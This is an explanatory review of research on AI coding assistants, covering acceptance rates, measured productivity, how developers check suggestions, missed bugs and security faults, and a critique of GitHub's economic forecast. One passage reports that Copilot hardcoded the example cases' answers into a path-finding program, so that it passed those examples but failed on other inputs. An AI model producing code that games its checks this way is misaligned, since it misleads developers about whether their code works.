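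In the same trial, developers produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. A company that counted lines would have recorded a large gain. Some of the extra code may have been useful, because developers sometimes did more than the task required when they had AI. But the result supports the trial's design, which fixed the tasks in advance and measured time.

Becker and colleagues measured the slowdown in 16 developers who knew their projects extremely well. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, and had strict standards. They say the result does not show that AI slows most developers, and they add that better systems might soon speed up even these 16.

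Newer AI tools may already save developers time. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. For ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out no effect.

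METR doesn't trust these estimates either, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back certain tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The tasks missing from the data were therefore probably the ones where AI helped most. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task had taken. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers are likely faster with AI in early 2026 than they were a year earlier, by an unknown amount. The 19% slowdown should therefore be read as a result about early 2025.

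METR has since tried cheaper methods. In another February report, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, based on 5,305 transcripts of staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. The estimates implied that the tool made the seven staff members involved between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks. METR considers this a soft upper bound and puts the true gain substantially lower. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the 2025 result in mind.

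### How well do feelings track output?

Across the wider literature, perceived gains also look better than measured ones. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different indicators of productivity or related concepts, though a typical study used about five. Effects were mostly positive in studies that relied on opinions, but neutral and negative results were considerably more common in those that used objective measures or statistical tests. Differences in tasks and participants may explain part of the contrast, which is why the reviewers didn't try to average the effects.

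Developers' self-reports and editor logs sometimes agree. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of surveyed developers said AI tools had increased their productivity, and editor logs showed that the number of characters typed rose faster among AI users than among non-users. But characters typed are a questionable measure of productivity for a tool that is supposed to save typing, and the users had chosen to use AI.

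Self-reports that are wrong on average can still be useful for comparing people. If every developer in the METR trial had overestimated the benefit by the same amount, the developers who felt most helped would still have been the ones AI helped most. To check whether that ranking held, researchers would need reliable estimates of each developer's perceived and measured gains. With 16 developers doing about 15 tasks each, any individual estimate would be very rough.

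If acceptance rate were connected to output only through how productive programmers feel, it would be a weak predictor of output. Even if felt and measured gains correlated at 0.5 across people, which seems generous given the evidence above, acceptance rate would correlate with measured gains at only 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 and account for about 1.4% of their variation. But acceptance might also be connected to output in ways that programmers don't notice, so the relationship needs testing directly.

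### Do programmers who accept more gain more?

The largest study of Copilot use and output comes from Microsoft. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 of its software engineers over 43 weeks in 2025. Heavy users may differ from light users in skill, team or type of work, so the researchers compared each engineer's heavy weeks with the same engineer's other weeks. Their statistical model predicts the number of completed pull requests:

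ln(expected pull requests) = β₁ × coding time + β₂ × browser time + usage effect + engineer effect + week effect

The engineer effect controls for everything about a person that stays the same throughout the year, and the week effect controls for whatever affects everyone at once, such as a holiday. The two time terms control for how much the engineer worked. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, a usage effect of β multiplies pull requests by e^β. For the weeks of heaviest use, β was 0.340, or 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks without Copilot.

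| Copilot interactions in the week | Share of weeks | Pull requests, compared with no use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | – |
| 1 to 41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| 42 to 164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

This study is observational, since nobody assigned engineers to weeks of heavy or light Copilot use. Reading the 40.5% as an effect of Copilot requires assuming conditional independence, which means that after adjusting for the engineer, the week, and the hours spent coding and browsing, nothing else that affects pull requests is associated with Copilot use. An engineer might work the same hours on a clearly specified feature one week and a vague one the next. If the clear feature leads to more Copilot use and would have produced more pull requests anyway, the assumption fails and the estimate is too high.

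The data cannot prove that the assumption holds, but Heilman and colleagues ran seven checks for ways it might fail or the result might mislead. In one, they looked at use of Microsoft's AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs instead of coding use. This predicted almost no change in pull requests, so a temporary rise in general enthusiasm for AI is an unlikely explanation. An engineer's use of Copilot predicted only 1% to 2% more pull requests from teammates, which is evidence against shared deadlines as the cause. Engineers also did not seem to be splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the increase was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files. The increase remained when the researchers excluded changes to documentation and settings.

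In weeks of heavy Copilot use, engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that engineers were not simply writing more code by reviewing less. But code suggestions do little for someone reading a colleague's work, so engineers might have been more productive in those weeks for reasons other than Copilot. The researchers acknowledge that easier tasks and bursts of motivation remain possible explanations.

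The type of work can also skew the estimate, because an hour of writing new code generates more interactions than an hour of hunting for a bug and probably leads to more finished changes. Controlling for total time in the editor doesn't remove this difference. But the estimate also leaves out a likely benefit. If Copilot lets an engineer finish the same work in fewer hours, controlling for time removes that saving from the estimate. The true effect could be smaller or larger than 40.5%, though a real but smaller gain seems the most natural reading.

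The study also doesn't show whether acceptance rate tracks output, because it links output to the total number of suggestions, prompts and acceptances. An engineer who sees 200 suggestions in a week and accepts 10 has 210 interactions, which puts that week in the top group with an acceptance rate of 5%. One who sees 50 and accepts 30 has an acceptance rate of 60%, but only 80 interactions, which puts the week in the group below.

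A direct test would compare each programmer's acceptance rate with the time or output they personally gained, and none of these studies does so. The link may be weak. Jiang and colleagues found that developers accepted more suggestions in projects with a history of high acceptance, and when less code came before the cursor. Someone could therefore have a high rate because of the project they work on or because they often start new files. AI might save the most time on such work. People with high rates would then gain more, but the gain would come from the kind of work they do, so a manager could not produce it by encouraging others to accept more suggestions.

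### Does raising acceptance raise output?

The most direct evidence comes from *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that changed the model behind the suggestions and measured both acceptance and speed. (Mozannar also led the earlier study of 21 Copilot users.) In the 2024 experiment, 243 participants, about 80% of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many programming tasks as they could on a website built for the study. A task counted as complete when the code passed a set of hidden tests. One group had no AI, three had autocomplete and four had a chat window.

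One autocomplete group used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the other two used the larger and smaller versions of Meta's Code Llama. The chat groups used chat versions of these three models or the stronger GPT-4o. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which they added later. In the table, acceptance and helpfulness are for autocomplete only. The times combine each model's autocomplete and chat users, and are compared with the 400 seconds per task that people without AI needed.

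| Model | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness, out of 10 | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | −78 seconds |
| Code Llama, smaller (7b) | 9% | 4.2 | +10 seconds |
| Code Llama, larger (34b) | 5% | 3.3 | −64 seconds |

Ranking the three models by acceptance rate gave the same order as ranking them by users' ratings of helpfulness, which fits GitHub's finding that acceptance rate is associated with users' opinions. The order by speed was different. The larger Code Llama had the lowest acceptance rate, yet its users were more than a minute faster per task than users of the smaller one. Choosing between the two by acceptance rate would have favored the smaller model, which saved no time. No model made a significant difference to the number of tasks completed.

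The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. GPT-3.5 ranked first on both acceptance and speed, so the mismatch depends entirely on the two versions of Code Llama. The difference in their acceptance rates could be due to chance (p = 0.19), and so could the 64 seconds saved with the larger version (p = 0.12). A bigger problem is that the times combine autocomplete users with chat users, who make up half of the comparison and had no suggestions to accept. Mozannar and colleagues say that better models generally made people faster in the autocomplete and chat groups separately too, but each group had only about 25 to 35 people.

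The comparison is cleaner among chat users. Those with the larger Code Llama finished tasks 22.8% faster than those with the smaller one, and the difference is probably real, with a confidence interval from 2.8% to 38.7%. The closest equivalent to accepting a suggestion in chat is copying code from a reply. People copied from 27% of the larger model's replies and 29% of the smaller one's, so the copying rate did not reflect the difference in speed.

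Participants' comments help explain why they rejected so many of the larger Code Llama's suggestions. Of the comments on its autocomplete, 54% complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for the smaller Code Llama and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Timing also mattered, since participants were three to ten times as likely to accept a suggestion they requested with a keyboard shortcut as one that appeared automatically. Among requested suggestions, the larger Code Llama seemed to do better than the smaller one. A model can evidently lose acceptances because its suggestions appear at bad moments, yet still help when people want it.

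Persistence, the share of accepted suggestions still unaltered in the code after a set time, matched speed better than acceptance rate did. The researchers measured it after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger Code Llama survived more often than those from the smaller Code Llama. In GitHub's survey, persistence barely predicted how helpful people found Copilot, so it may be a better guide to speed than to opinion. But with only three models, the match with speed could easily be a coincidence.

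Companies can also raise the acceptance rate just by showing fewer suggestions. JetBrains did this, but its suggestions supplied no more of its users' code than before. Microsoft made a similar change to Copilot by no longer repeating suggestions that users had ignored. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams (2026) report that this change reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4% with the same model.

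The same teams tested a new model that handles both completions and edits elsewhere in the code. Compared with the previous setup, the new model and its display settings reduced dismissed suggestions by about 10%, although this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The number of characters that users accepted and kept fell slightly, if anything, which could also be chance, so fewer rejections did not clearly go with more useful code.

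These experiments randomly assign users to different versions of Copilot, which is the right way to test whether raising acceptance raises output. But the reported outcomes are events in the editor, such as how quickly suggestions appear and how many of them users accept, dismiss or ignore. Heilman and colleagues, who count pull requests at the same company, decided against comparing versions because it would measure only the marginal improvement between them. That improvement is what matters for judging acceptance rate. Counting pull requests in Microsoft's existing experiments would show whether the versions with higher acceptance also help engineers finish more work.

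## What happens after a suggestion is accepted, and is the accepted code correct?

Neither the number of finished pull requests nor the acceptance rate measures whether code is correct. Programmers often press Tab before deciding whether a suggestion is good, as Mozannar and colleagues found when they studied what 21 Copilot users were doing between logged events.

### What programmers do between the logged events

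The participants all worked at one large organisation, and 11 of them had never used Copilot. Each spent up to about 20 minutes on one of eight programming tasks, nearly always in Python. Immediately afterwards, they watched a screen recording of their session, which the researchers had split at every logged event, and labelled what they had been doing in each segment.

The programmers chose from twelve activity states, which the researchers had drawn up from their own use of Copilot and refined in pilot sessions. Some are ordinary programming activities, such as writing new code, debugging or looking up documentation. Five exist only because of Copilot: waiting for a suggestion, writing a comment to prompt one, checking one, editing one, and "deferring thought", which means accepting a suggestion without fully checking it but planning to check it later.

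On average, participants spent 22.4% of a session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and the five Copilot activities took 51.5%. Every participant spent more than a fifth of the session on those five. Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so we can't tell from these figures whether this time was well spent.

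Acceptance also depended heavily on what participants were doing when a suggestion appeared. They accepted 80% of the suggestions they stopped to check, but only 12% of those that appeared while they were thinking about what to write next, and 7% of those that appeared while they were writing. Many rejections are therefore poor evidence that the code was bad.

### Accepting first and checking later

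Participants labelled 61 segments of their recordings as deferred thought, and they accepted 98% of the suggestions shown in those segments. They accepted about 348 suggestions in all, so roughly one in six acceptances came before a proper check. Not counting these as acceptances would lower the group's acceptance rate from 34% to about 28%.

Mozannar and colleagues give two reasons why programmers accept suggestions before judging them. First, suggestions appear in uniform grey, and the editor adds syntax colouring, which distinguishes keywords, names and numbers, only once they are accepted. Some people accept a suggestion just to read it more easily. Second, Copilot sometimes offered code one line at a time, and a single line may make no sense alone. In the paper's example, Copilot writes a program for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, line by line. An early line calls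 a function named "cost" that doesn't exist yet. Copilot supplies this function a few lines later, but it relies on another function that is still missing. The programmer has to accept the later lines before judging the early one.

Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking first, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting. The difference in length was much less clear, although the researchers had guessed that people would put off checking longer suggestions. The suggestions they put off checking averaged 76 characters and the others 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

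### The checking time that telemetry misses

Suppose a programmer accepts a six-line suggestion one second after it appears, reads the code for twenty seconds, notices that it fails on an empty list, and spends ten seconds fixing it. Then the next suggestion appears. The log records only when each suggestion was shown and when the first was accepted. An analyst who measures the time from shown to accepted gets one second, which looks like an easy, confident decision. The checking and fixing fall in the 30-second gap before the next suggestion, and the analyst can't tell whether the programmer spent that time checking the code, typing new code or answering the phone.

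When participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study deferred checking a suggestion until after they had accepted it, they spent an average of 3.3 seconds on it before accepting, or 15.2 seconds including the later checking. A few long checks account for much of this increase, since the median rose only from 2.0 to 6.5 seconds. Participants went straight on to check 53% of deferred suggestions, and they may have checked some of the others later, along with neighbouring lines. They also rechecked 19% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting, which raised the average time for that group from 4.0 to 7.0 seconds. The researchers report that their analysis nearly doubles the estimate of how much time programmers spend dealing with suggestions.

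The exact number of seconds deserves little weight because the study was small, used the August 2022 version of Copilot, and let participants give each piece of recording only one label. But a small study can still establish that people often check code after accepting it, and that the log doesn't record this checking.

Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring persistence instead, but errors that programmers fail to notice persist too.

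### How many errors do programmers catch?

One of the 21 participants wanted to find the two most strongly correlated variables in a data set. In their first comment, they asked for the position of the largest value in the table of correlations, "excluding 1". Copilot's code returned values instead of positions, so the participant reworded the comment and accepted the next suggestion, which finds the position of the largest value in the whole table. Every variable has a correlation of 1 with itself, so unless the participant had already removed those entries, the accepted line finds variables paired with themselves. Mozannar and colleagues use the exchange to illustrate how people refine their prompts, but don't discuss whether the code worked.

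In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three small Java projects in which Copilot had written some of the code. The researchers had chosen prompts that made Copilot produce bugs, 12 in total, so they knew where the errors were and could count the ones participants missed. Participants had 20 minutes per project to find and repair the bugs. They could run the code and ask Copilot for help, but could not search the web.

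The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. These participants fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.04). Even the informed group left 42% of the bugs unfixed, although everyone's task was to find and fix them. A programmer who has just accepted a suggestion is more like the informed group, because they know where the code came from, but they may be thinking about the next line instead of looking for bugs. A colleague who reads the code later is more like the uninformed group, in which 11 of 14 participants did not realise that an AI had written it.

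An eye tracker recorded participants' gaze 60 times a second. They often looked back and forth between the code and the comment that had prompted it, apparently to check whether the two matched. The informed participants spent more time with their eyes fixed on the text and reported more effort, so catching more errors seems to have taken more work.

Some of the bugs were obvious to anyone who read the code, such as an instruction that gave a lion feathers, but others were easier to miss. In a path-finding task, Copilot had written the answers to the example cases directly into the program, so it would look correct when run on those examples but fail on other inputs.

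Working developers report missing errors too. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 users of AI coding tools in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers. All but one said they had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. A single bug in years of work would be enough for a yes, so this doesn't show how often it happens. Only 25% said they read every line before running the code, and those who said they read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (ρ = −0.53). People who like to think of themselves as careful may underreport their bugs, which would exaggerate this link. But careless readers probably also overlook some of theirs, which would make the true link stronger than the reported one.

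Reading the code may not be enough to catch its bugs. In *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 19 interviewees said AI-generated code contains subtle bugs that are hard to spot through simple inspection.

### Security faults in code that works

Security faults are especially easy to miss because a program can do everything its author wanted and still be unsafe. In the best-known experiment on this, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, five security-related tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant based on Codex, the model behind Copilot at the time, and 14 to work without it. The assistant's answers appeared in a separate panel, so they treated copying an answer into the editor as accepting it.

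| Task | Secure answers, with assistant | Secure answers, without | AI outputs copied, users without security experience | AI outputs copied, users with security experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% | 22% | 9% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 15% | 17% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% | 5% | 5% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
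| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

In the database task, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a name. One of the 14 people without the assistant did. The assistant's code tended to paste the user's text straight into the database command, which works with ordinary names.

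On every task, people with the assistant nevertheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. Among people with the assistant, those who wrote insecure answers also trusted it more than those who wrote secure ones. On the folder task, their average trust ratings were 4.0 for insecure answers and 1.5 for secure ones, though only four of them had written secure answers.

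The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. After the researchers controlled for experience and corrected for multiple tests, the assistant had no significant effect on security in any single task, and the pooled result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes other experiments from those years with milder results. One study of 58 students found at most 10% more critical security bugs with Codex, and another found that Copilot users wrote more secure code on complex problems.

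The copying figures allow a rough comparison between acceptance and quality, but they show no clear pattern, and five tasks are too few to establish much. Participants copied most often on the database task, which also had the largest share of secure answers among people with the assistant. Perry and colleagues also compared each participant's answer with the assistant's closest output. They found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits, so secure code rarely came from accepting a suggestion unchanged.

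Mousavi and colleagues ran an experiment with 44 professional developers and a newer version of Copilot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each developer did one Java task with Copilot and another without it. The harder task was to connect a program to a user's Gmail account through Google's login system. Of the 22 developers who did this task with Copilot, 20 got it working, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of the 22 who did it without Copilot, in 62 minutes on average.

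None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the developers knew the researchers would assess security. On the easier task, which was to open an encrypted connection to a server, nobody's code checked that the server's certificate matched its name. Without this check, an attacker may be able to impersonate the server. Few developers realised that anything was wrong. When asked if they agreed that their solution was secure, they disagreed in only 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

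If nobody meets a security standard, it can't show whether Copilot made the code slightly safer or less safe. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) used a graded score. The researchers asked 159 developers from a freelancing site to build part of a web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. They then checked each working program for five common weaknesses. Programs passed an average of 2.07 checks with free Gemini, 2.26 with paid Gemini and 1.81 without AI, and the differences were not statistically significant.

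Gemini users said they had adopted about 57% of its suggestions. They rated the security of their programs at about 5.4 out of 7, even though the programs failed more than half of the checks. But developers without AI were nearly as confident, at 5.2, and their programs did no better. Gemini seemed to help with some weaknesses but not others. Insecure password storage appeared in 40% of the programs written without AI and 19% of those written with it. Around 95% of programs in both groups were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website sends commands in the name of a logged-in user.

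The two experiments from 2026 therefore don't support the claim that AI users write less secure code than other people, but they do show that developers keep insecure AI code without recognising it, much as they miss faults in their own. Asking for security explicitly can help, because AI assistants don't apply security constraints by default, according to *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026). When Mousavi and colleagues returned to the developers' saved chats and asked Copilot to review the code, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption standards, but added the missing server-name check in only 42% of cases.

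All these experiments used older models, and current models make fewer mistakes. None tested whether people who accept a larger share of suggestions end up with more faults in their code.

### When a wrong suggestion still helps

A suggestion doesn't have to be correct to be useful. Mozannar and colleagues cite interviews by Weisz and colleagues in which developers said they did not need a perfect model, which fits GitHub's template explanation. Whether a wrong suggestion helps depends on what the error costs. The expected time a programmer spends on a suggestion they accept is roughly

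time = C + w × [s × R + (1 − s) × L]

Here C is the time spent checking the suggestion, w is the chance that it is wrong, and s is the chance that the programmer notices the error. R is the time to fix an error immediately, and L is the time lost later if it goes unnoticed. The suggestion saves time if the total is less than the time needed to write the code by hand, including the time lost to the programmer's own mistakes.

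In an invented example, writing the code by hand takes 60 seconds, checking the suggestion takes 15, repairing it takes 20, and an unnoticed error adds ten minutes of work later. If the suggestion is wrong 40% of the time, a programmer who sees every error spends 23 seconds on average, less than half the time needed to write the code by hand. A programmer who sees only half the errors spends 139 seconds and would have done better without the tool. To break even, a programmer must catch about 84% of the errors. If the suggestion is wrong only 5% of the time, even the programmer who misses half the errors saves time, spending about 31 seconds. Better models therefore reduce the average time lost to careless acceptance, provided that the remaining errors don't take much longer to deal with.

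If the two programmers both pressed Tab after one second, their records would be the same. Their acceptance rates could be identical even if one saved time and the other lost it.

Some errors are easier to see than others. When Copilot put a calculator's buttons in the wrong places in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, anyone who ran the program could see the problem. An SQL injection fault doesn't appear in normal use, so a programmer has to know about such faults to look for one. One Gemini user in the study by Jost and colleagues admitted knowing too little about security to tell whether the code was insecure. Programmers can also reject correct code. Another participant replaced Gemini's correct way of passing values to a database with an incorrect one, and only later discovered the mistake.

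Repairing a suggestion can also take a lot of work. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants found so many faults in a piece of Copilot's code that they deleted nearly all of it and started again. One spent so long working out the details that they thought they might write it all themselves next time. A suggestion like this can create more work than no suggestion would, even if the programmer finds every error.

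Better tools can make errors easier to see. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) cites an experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues in which AI-generated code took less effort to check when the program's values were continuously displayed as it ran. But the participants could read the code. Sato also analysed 18 public accounts of building software with AI, including one by a woman with no programming experience who rebuilt her application three times. She could see that it was broken, but couldn't read the code well enough to find out what had gone wrong.

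## Do less experienced developers accept more suggestions, and why?

Less experienced developers seem to accept more of Copilot's suggestions. The gap ranges from half a percentage point between junior and senior engineers at Microsoft to nearly six points between the least and most active GitHub users, depending on how experience is defined. Most of these people already write software, unlike novices, who are students still learning to program. The reason for the gap matters more than its size. The acceptance rate would rise whether the suggestions suit less experienced developers better or those developers let more bad code through.

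### Where the finding comes from

*Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, published in Communications of the ACM in March 2024, reports that junior developers accepted a higher share of suggestions and reported larger productivity gains. Later papers usually credit this finding to Ziegler and colleagues, but their 2022 paper, an earlier version of the study, contains no analysis by experience. The survey asked respondents how proficient they were in the language they used most with Copilot and how much programming experience they had overall, according to *What is the real effect of GitHub Copilot on developer efficiency?*, a summary by the blogger Keep Coding.

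*The Widening Gap* (2024), a study of novice programmers, also summarizes the result as showing that the least experienced users tend to accept the most suggestions. These summaries give the direction of the difference but not its size, and in a sample of about 2,000 people even a tiny difference could be statistically significant.

Researchers also disagree about what the finding means. O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations: inexperienced programmers may benefit most from assistance, or they may not be critical enough of what the tool offers. *The Widening Gap* objects to using acceptance as a measure for novices at all, because students could be accepting code that is wrong or that they do not understand. GitHub had settled on the first explanation a year earlier, in a much larger study.

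### Nearly a million Copilot users

That study, *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), used telemetry from 934,533 Copilot users, who accepted nearly 30% of suggestions on average. Thomas Dohmke was GitHub's chief executive at the time. His co-authors worked at the consulting firm Keystone.AI, and Marco Iansiti was also at Harvard Business School.

Developers were sorted into five equal groups by experience, measured as the number of actions each had performed in GitHub repositories (stored projects with their history) before starting to use Copilot. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions, and the most active fifth accepted 26.2%. With so many developers, chance is not a plausible explanation for the 5.7-point gap.

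But activity on GitHub is a rough measure of experience. A programmer with twenty years' experience at a bank that stores its code elsewhere could rank in the bottom fifth, while a student with a dozen hobby projects could rank near the top. The analysis also left out anyone with no earlier activity on GitHub, which probably removed many beginners. So the 31.9% describes people who had used GitHub a little, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the acceptance rate of novices.

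Acceptance also rose the longer people used Copilot, although it was lower among developers with more experience on GitHub. ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted* reports rates of 28.9% in the first three months, 32.1% in the next three, and close to 34% by the sixth month. Dohmke and colleagues take the rise to mean that developers learn to use the tool and come to trust it, and the higher rate among less active developers to mean that these developers benefit more.

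The rise over time has other possible causes. People who disliked Copilot may have dropped out, leaving more enthusiastic users in the average. Dohmke and colleagues partly address this, reporting that the number of accepted suggestions still rose after they accounted for fixed differences between individuals. But Copilot also changed, and they mention product improvements as one reason for the increase. Growing trust could also have a downside if people check suggestions less as they get used to the tool.

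The study also did not measure whether anyone finished more work. Dohmke and colleagues say they use acceptance rate "as an indicator of impact and productivity", citing a "strong correlation" between acceptance and reported productivity in the 2022 survey, although that correlation was only 0.24. They titled their chart of acceptance by experience as if it showed who benefits most, but it shows only acceptance rates. They mention in a footnote ongoing research into whether developers rely too much on acceptance rates, but do not take it into account in their conclusions.

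### From 30% of suggestions to $1.5 trillion

*Sea Change in Software Development* also bases an economic forecast on the acceptance rate. It reports that users accept about 30% of suggestions, and some pages later describes Copilot as "contributing approximately 30% of code". It then treats this as a 30% gain in productivity, which would add the equivalent of 15 million developers to the 45 million projected for 2030. At nearly $100,000 each, the extra developers would add $1.5 trillion to the world economy.

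The acceptance rate is the share of Copilot's suggestions that a developer accepts, not the share of the finished code that Copilot supplied. Suppose Copilot shows a developer 100 one-line suggestions and the developer accepts 30. If the developer also types 120 lines by hand, Copilot has supplied 30 of 150 lines, or 20%. If the developer types only 30 lines by hand, Copilot has supplied half. The acceptance rate is 30% in both cases. At Zoominfo, Bakal and colleagues found a much lower acceptance rate for lines than for suggestions, but the rate for lines is also a share of what Copilot offered.

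A tool that wrote 30% of the code would not necessarily raise productivity by 30% either. If a developer spends a third of the week writing code, and Copilot removes 30% of that time without adding any for checking, the week's work takes 10% less time and the developer can do about 11% more. If Copilot instead took over 30% of the whole job, including meetings and debugging, the developer could do about 43% more. Estimating the gain therefore requires knowing how developers spend their time and how long they take to check suggestions. Dohmke and colleagues call 30% conservative because two other studies found 46% and 55%, but one was an experiment at the Australian bank Westpac and the other was the timed HTTP server task, which probably suited Copilot.

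The next step either contains an arithmetic error or rounds generously, since 30 percent of 45 million is 13.5 million, not 15 million. The calculation also assumes that all 45 million developers use such tools and gain equally. The 45 million is itself a projection, based on an estimated 27 million developers in 2023 and a McKinsey forecast that developing and deploying new technology could create 20 to 50 million jobs by 2030.

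The value of each extra developer comes from a forecast by Korn Ferry, a recruitment and consulting firm, that a shortage of 85.2 million skilled workers by 2030 would lead to a loss of $8.4 trillion, or about $98,600 per worker. The forecast covers many occupations besides programming, and *Sea Change in Software Development* acknowledges in a footnote that it may be too high for developers alone. Correcting only the multiplication, which gives 13.5 million developers, lowers the total to $1.33 trillion. The paper's summary says the gain could be "over" $1.5 trillion, but its calculation gives "as much as" $1.5 trillion.

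A productivity gain of around 30% is still possible, but the acceptance rate isn't evidence for it. A tool with a 60% acceptance rate would not make developers 60% more productive. Experiments that counted finished work provide better evidence.

### Three field experiments

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three randomised trials of Copilot in ordinary office work. Microsoft began the first in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States, and offered Copilot to about half of them. The consulting company Accenture began the second in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. The third took place that autumn at an unnamed electronics manufacturer, which invited 3,054 developers to use Copilot, in random order, over about six weeks. The analysis covered 4,867 people, after exclusions such as those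 who were not software developers, had changed organisation or had no usable data.

Many developers ignored the offer. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft group who could have Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminder emails in February 2023 to raise the figure to 42.5%. A plain comparison between those offered Copilot and those not offered it would therefore greatly understate what it does for the people who use it. The researchers corrected for this with a method called instrumental variables, which in its simplest form is a division:

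effect on users = difference in output between the groups ÷ difference in the share using Copilot

During the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers who were offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests than those who were not. The published estimates imply that Copilot use was about 18 percentage points higher on average in the group with the offer. Dividing 3.9% by 0.18 gives an effect of about 22% on developers who took up Copilot because of the offer. The preferred estimates use a longer period and give more weight to weeks when the two groups' use of Copilot differed most.

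*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* estimates that Copilot increased completed pull requests by 26%, averaged over the three companies. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's is statistically distinguishable from zero. *Management Science* has since accepted the paper, with a warning added to the abstract that results vary across experiments. Including incomplete data from an earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after mass layoffs, lowers the average gain to 21%.

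An average gain of 26% is close to the 30% that Dohmke and colleagues assumed, but about 30% to 40% of developers in these experiments never tried Copilot. If 70% of 45 million developers each gained 26%, they would add the equivalent of 8.2 million developers, not 15 million. At the same value per person, that would be worth about $0.8 trillion. This estimate shows how much the total depends on assumptions unrelated to acceptance rates, but it is not a better forecast, because adoption has surely risen since the experiments.

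### Adoption, acceptance and output at Microsoft

For the Microsoft trial, Cui and colleagues also had each developer's hiring date, job level and earlier output. They split the developers into halves by time at the company and by the number of pull requests completed before the trial, and into junior and senior by job level. For each group, the table shows the share of developers who had tried Copilot by the end of the data, the share of suggestions that users accepted, and Copilot's estimated effect on pull requests.

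| Group | Tried Copilot | Suggestions accepted | Change in pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at Microsoft | 81.6% | 25.4% | +39% |
| Longer time at Microsoft | 72.1% | 24.3% | +13% |
| Junior level | 79.2% | 25.2% | +40% |
| Senior level | 74.4% | 24.7% | +7% |
| Lower earlier output | – | 25.9% | +33% |
| Higher earlier output | – | 24.2% | +24% |

In every pair, the less experienced or less productive half accepted more suggestions and gained more. Recent hires were also more likely to keep using Copilot after the first month. These results are the best evidence that higher acceptance and larger gains go together across groups, because developers were offered Copilot at random and their gains were measured by finished work, not opinions.

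Most of the differences could be due to chance. Of the three gaps in acceptance, only the one by earlier output is statistically significant (p = 0.01). The p-values are 0.14 for the gap by time at the company and 0.51 for the gap by job level. None of the gaps in output is significant (p = 0.21, 0.13 and 0.65). The differences in commits and builds (attempts to turn the code into a running program) are in the same direction, but these estimates come from the same people and are just as noisy.

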